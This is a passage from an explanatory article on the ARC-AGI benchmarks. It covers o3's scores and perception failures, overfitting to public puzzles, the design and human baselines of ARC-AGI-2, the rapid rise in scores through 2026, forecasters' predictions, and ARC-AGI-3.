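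The gap between o3 and people is smaller than the last column suggests. o3 gave a correct grid with the intended rule on about 55% of the test grids (75.6% × 72.7%). People did so on 54% if every unclear rule counts as unintended, and on about two thirds if the unclear rules resemble the rest. When the researchers ran a subset three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half the cases. They tested the released o3, so their findings apply only indirectly to o3-preview.

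When given images, the models were better at finding rules than at giving the answers. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. Another study, *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), tested models that read images on three other sets of ARC-like puzzles and attributed about 80% of their failures to misperception. Scores can therefore understate how often models find the right rule, and they can also include correct answers reached by shortcuts.

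### What o3 got wrong

o3-preview's failures point to perception as well. At high compute it missed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. Within days of the announcement, the blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the results by the total number of cells in each puzzle's demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on small puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells. o3 held up until perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to cope with grids of that size gains a large part of the benchmark at once.

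In the data that LeGris and colleagues collected, how often people solved a puzzle did not depend on its size. o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones. A language model receives a grid as one long line of text, in which two vertically adjacent cells can be 60 tokens apart. In several cases o3 seemed to have found the right rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

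Larger puzzles might simply need more reasoning, so anokas tested o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on puzzles with every row and column doubled. This leaves the rule much the same but quadruples the number of cells. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved at normal size, it solved only 8 after they were enlarged. Chance plays some part, because o1-mini doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. But it had repeated 39 of 57 earlier successes at normal size, so chance can't explain most of the drop.

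This evidence counts against Chollet's claim to Patel that the grids were easy for a language model to read. If GPT-4o failed partly because it lost its place in long rows of digits, then its 5% score understated its reasoning ability, and the jump in score from GPT-4o to o3 overstates how much reasoning improved. Patel's suggestion that models trained on images would cope better also looks weak, given how badly the ConceptARC models did with images.

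### Is o3 the "LLM" that people were arguing about?

In December 2024, Willison doubted that o3 still counted as a large language model, because it seemed to do much more than predict the next token. By McAleese's description, it clearly does count. The label matters because Chollet's forecast was about whether "an LLM" would reach 80%.

Chollet's own words in June make it hard for him to exempt o3 from his criticism, which was about models that stay frozen while they answer. If OpenAI's staff are right, o3 is one of those models and simply writes for much longer. Chollet would reply that the chain of reasoning it writes is itself the new program, so the adaptation happens in the text. That is a reasonable position, but it concedes that a frozen network can adapt, which he had seemed to deny.

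Whether pretraining scaling failed is a separate question, and easier to test. A model clearly doesn't need to be large to do well on this benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B later matched o3-preview's 87.5%, although small models may have learned from the output of larger ones. Chollet and colleagues describe two more extreme cases. The Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised puzzle-solver with seven million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, reached 20%. Neither shows how much size contributed to o3's score. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same reinforcement learning to base models of different sizes and compare their scores on unseen puzzles. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they have neither the base models nor the training method.

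### Did it adapt, or had it practised?

Chollet had warned in advance about models trained on masses of similar puzzles, and o3-preview's training included 300 of the public ones.

Practice alone does not seem to be enough. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that two ordinary language models, from Mistral and Meta, scored below 10% on 100 ARC puzzles after being fine-tuned on a few hundred others. That was light fine-tuning, though, and heavier preparation works much better. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports 71.6% on the public evaluation set for an open-source system built specially for ARC, above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured for people.

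There is good evidence that later models have absorbed ARC material. Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only digits and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model still wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour code. The researchers concluded that a model can now overfit without memorising any answers, because the hidden puzzles are so similar to the public ones. They couldn't say how much this raises scores or whether companies do it on purpose.

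Beger and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure it. They replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks and symbols, which changes nothing about the puzzles, and gave the public evaluation set to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They attributed the loss of about 14 points to overfitting to the digits, though some of it may have occurred because language models handle rows of punctuation less well. Even with the symbols, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the average online worker, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the format.

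A solver that knows a rule should also be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* tests this with five further tasks on each rule, labelled definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the public training puzzles, GPT-5.4 got 84.2% of output grids right but passed all five tasks for only 46.6% of puzzles. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 89.1% and 58.2%. Part of the gap exists because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. But if GPT-5.4's successes on the five tasks had been unrelated, it would have passed all of them for only 34% of puzzles, so its grasp of a rule does carry over from one task to another, though unreliably.

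None of these tests used o3-preview. Only OpenAI can run the direct test, which would be to retrain it without the ARC puzzles and compare the scores. Chollet told Patel that his standard was a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapts to something truly new relative to its training data. No single benchmark can provide that, especially one whose puzzles have been public since 2019.

### Does an expensive solution count?

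Before o3, Greenblatt had argued that high running costs should not disqualify a method. He wrote that a system that can do a task at ten times the price of human labour will probably do it far more cheaply within a few years, so the expensive version is a useful early warning. That is what happened. Chollet largely agreed, and in December 2024 he told readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

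But price is only a proxy for efficiency as Chollet defines it, which concerns knowledge and practice. Falling prices therefore resolve the economic objection to o3 but not his theoretical one. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues made a similar distinction, writing that the remaining obstacles to the accuracy required for the Grand Prize were mostly engineering, while efficiency needed new science. Running costs are also an erratic measure. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Deep Think used 138,000.

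Pfister and Jud complain that the competition limits the computing power a system can use to solve puzzles but ignores what went into training it. Counting both would change the ranking. CompressARC learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, its score of 20% may be more impressive than o3-preview's 87.5%, although its designers' choices are also a kind of prior knowledge. People are harder to compare this way because, as Patel pointed out to Chollet, human spatial sense is the product of a very long evolution, and nobody knows how to count that.

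## ARC-AGI-2: the harder replacement and how long it lasted

ARC-AGI-2 was in development years before o3, although it came out on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that they began work on it in late 2021, when the only public contest so far had ended with a winning score of 20%. In its post on o3, ARC Prize put the start slightly later, in 2022.

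The organisers list several faults in the old test. Brute force could solve about half of it. The public evaluation puzzles tended to be easier than the private ones, which may be another reason why o3-preview scored seven points higher on the public set than on the semi-private one. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in all four contests and had given out roughly 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little, but teams can learn from thousands of them what works on those particular puzzles. And because a bright person could get 97% or more without much effort, the test could not measure ability above that level. Some of these faults can't have been reasons for starting work on the replacement in 2021, since three of the four contests came later.

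Reasoning models influenced the final version of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) said at the launch that it had studied where these systems failed and designed new puzzles around those failures.

### How the puzzles changed

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the original but has 1,000 training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers removed every evaluation puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved.

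Most of the old puzzles had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". The new ones usually have larger grids, more objects and several rules that affect one another. Chollet and colleagues describe four sources of difficulty:

- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that has its shape.
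- Each step depends on the one before. The position of the second object decides where the third one goes, so the solver can't jump to the end.
- The rule changes with context. Shapes stack up on the left or on the right, for example, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- Some objects are symbols. In one puzzle, small rectangles with holes in them act as a key, which tells the solver what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes.

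According to ARC Prize, reasoning models tried mirroring symbols and checking them for symmetry, but did not work out that the symbols stood for something. The same models could reliably find and apply the rules in puzzles that had only one or two.

People also took longer to solve the new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports a lower average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for its puzzles, which is still more than five times the ARC-AGI-1 average.

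### What people scored

ARC Prize tested 407 people in person between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of those inputs were not included in the benchmark. Programmers and people with a mathematical background did not do clearly better than anyone else. A puzzle could be included in an evaluation set only if at least two people solved it within two attempts.

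At the launch, ARC Prize published two human scores, 60% for the average participant and 100% for a "human panel". The 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle in the evaluation sets, which was the condition for including it. No participant scored 100%, but The Decoder reported that a panel of ten experts had. ARC Prize's table made this mistake easier to make by listing the figure next to 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which was one person's actual score on the private set.

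The average human score is uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, used a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper to estimate it for the semi-private set. About 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a typical puzzle solved it, so the average was at most 53%. The paper also gives higher figures of 66% and 75%, but the post attributes the 75% to the easier training puzzles.

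ARC Prize gave people 90 minutes and paid them $5 per solution, which probably lowered the average score because they did best by skipping the hard puzzles. The two-solver rule raised it by removing puzzles that hardly anyone could solve, but it was a loose filter. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle gets in.

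Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that a smart person would score over 95% with no training. The study can't confirm this because each participant attempted only about 33 test inputs. An ordinary person's score of between 50% and 60% is the fairest figure for judging AI scores. The 100% figure shows only that the puzzles are solvable.

### A missing ability or a moved goalpost

On the day of the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote that early data suggested ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even at high compute. By the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% at low compute and perhaps 15–20% at high compute, based on the old puzzles carried over into the new benchmark. Chollet's forecast looks right, but only on the basis of that estimate, because ARC Prize has published no full test of o3-preview on ARC-AGI-2.

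The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. ARC Prize measured 1.9% at the low reasoning setting and 2.9% at medium, at a cost of $2.52 per puzzle. At the high setting, o3 answered only 15 of the 120 puzzles and got about one right. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. The brute-force program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6%, about two puzzles fewer than o3 at medium.

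One interpretation is that the new puzzles exposed abilities AI still lacked. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the result clear evidence that the best models were far from human-level general intelligence. It argued that a system that fails at things ordinary people can do is not AGI, although passing the benchmark would not be enough to show that a system is.

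The opposing complaint is that the organisers moved the goalposts. They had removed puzzles that machines could solve and added ones that were difficult for machines, which made a low opening score almost certain. They also said the new puzzles kept "the same relative ease for humans", but according to the LessWrong post, their own paper describes puzzles designed to be harder for people as well. The accuracy figures give the organisers some support. Online workers had averaged 60.2% on the old evaluation puzzles with two attempts, almost the same as the 60% that ARC Prize reported for the new ones. But ARC Prize's participants worked in a supervised room for $5 a solution, and needed much longer.

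The complaint fails as an accusation of bad faith, because the project was three years old when o3 appeared. Chollet had also proposed to recognise AGI by replacing beaten tests until nobody could make a new one. The complaint is stronger as a warning about what a 3% score means. The gap between o3 and the average person was real, but in a test built around the current weaknesses of AI, the size of the gap is little evidence of how long it will take to close.

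### From 3% to 95.8%

It closed quickly. The scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's December review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025) and its online results table, which gives no costs. The GPT-5.2 figures are from the LessWrong post.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting (OpenAI) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% (private set) | $0.20 |
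| 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest setting (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | not given |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | not given |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 95.0% | not given |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | not given |

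Poetiq, a start-up, used a refinement loop rather than training a new model. In this loop, software has a model propose a solution, checks it against the demonstrations and sends it back for revision until it fits. Greenblatt had done something similar with GPT-4o in June 2024, though with only one round of revision. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Within a week, GPT-5.2 almost matched that score without the loop, for a sixteenth of the price. Poetiq then applied its method to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public set for under $8 per puzzle, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

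AI caught up with the average person in December 2025, about nine months after ARC-AGI-2 launched. By then it was also cheaper than human testers. ARC Prize had spent $17 per puzzle on its testers, including attendance fees, and thought the true cost of human work was $2 to $5. By June 2026, less than fifteen months after the launch, the best score was above 85%, a level that had taken more than five years to reach on ARC-AGI-1. Familiarity with the public puzzles may have helped.

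Smaller models still have trouble with ARC-AGI-2. Qwen3.8-27B, which equalled o3-preview's best score on ARC-AGI-1, scored 42.4%. That is still at least double what ARC Prize had estimated for o3-preview at high compute, so two systems with the same score on ARC-AGI-1 can have very different scores on ARC-AGI-2.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 competition, each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles offline, or three minutes per puzzle, using four modest graphics processors and about $50 worth of computing. NVARC, which won from a field of 1,455 teams, trained on artificial puzzles and combined test-time training with a version of the Tiny Recursive Model. It scored 24.03%, which Vahdati and colleagues took as a sign of how hard ARC-AGI-2 was.

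Scores were much higher a year later. Organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private set.

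At the end of 2025, the best competition entry was 30 points behind the best system of any kind. By December 2026 the difference was less than five points, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. This casts some doubt on the organisers' view that reaching the Grand Prize target efficiently required new science, since the winning teams either found that science within a year or did not need it.

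EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, ARC Prize had changed the rules to promise the Grand Prize to the top score (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). Chen's 91.25% would also have met the original 85% requirement.

### The forecasters' second test

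Good Judgment Open again asked its users to predict the winning score, this time for the 2025 competition. They did well, giving a 54% chance to the correct range of 20–30% and another 28% to the range above it. But only 17 people took part, and the final forecast is from the close of the competition, after the leaderboard had shown provisional scores for months. The question mostly tested whether forecasters could read the leaderboard and allow for surprises, which the 2024 forecasters had not done well enough.

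Predictions about AI in general were too cautious. In late October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 6% chance that the top ARC-AGI-2 score in 2025 would be at least 50%. About six weeks later, ARC Prize verified Poetiq's score of 54%. The market's title leaves unclear which systems count. If it covered only competition entries, 6% was sensible, but if it covered any verified system, traders failed to foresee a large jump. At the same time, traders in another Manifold market gave a 32% chance that someone would claim the Grand Prize by the end of 2026. Chen won it less than a month before that deadline.

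Two individual predictions also turned out too low. The Effective Altruism Forum post predicted that AI models would be better in two years, "but only somewhat", and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress towards AGI. The top score on that leaderboard rose from 3% to 95.8% in under nineteen months. The LessWrong post described Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching 85% early in 2026 as a surprise, and predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6 scored exactly 95.0%, and GPT-6.2 then exceeded the predicted limit by 0.8 points, equivalent to one puzzle in a set of 120.

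### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to learn by playing what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. According to ARC Prize, GPT-5.6 raised it to 7.78% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. Some of the difficulty came from the testing software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after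 every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%, so here too 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, at a cost of about $26,000 for the whole test, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Preserving the reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost because the model spent less effort working the game out again. The standard software is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but the other version is closer to how a person plays, since people remember their recent thoughts. According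 to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the use of different settings as long as testers clearly report them and the costs. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%, and the best competition entry had reached 72.56%, leaving the benchmark's $700,000 Grand Prize unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas, in early 2027.
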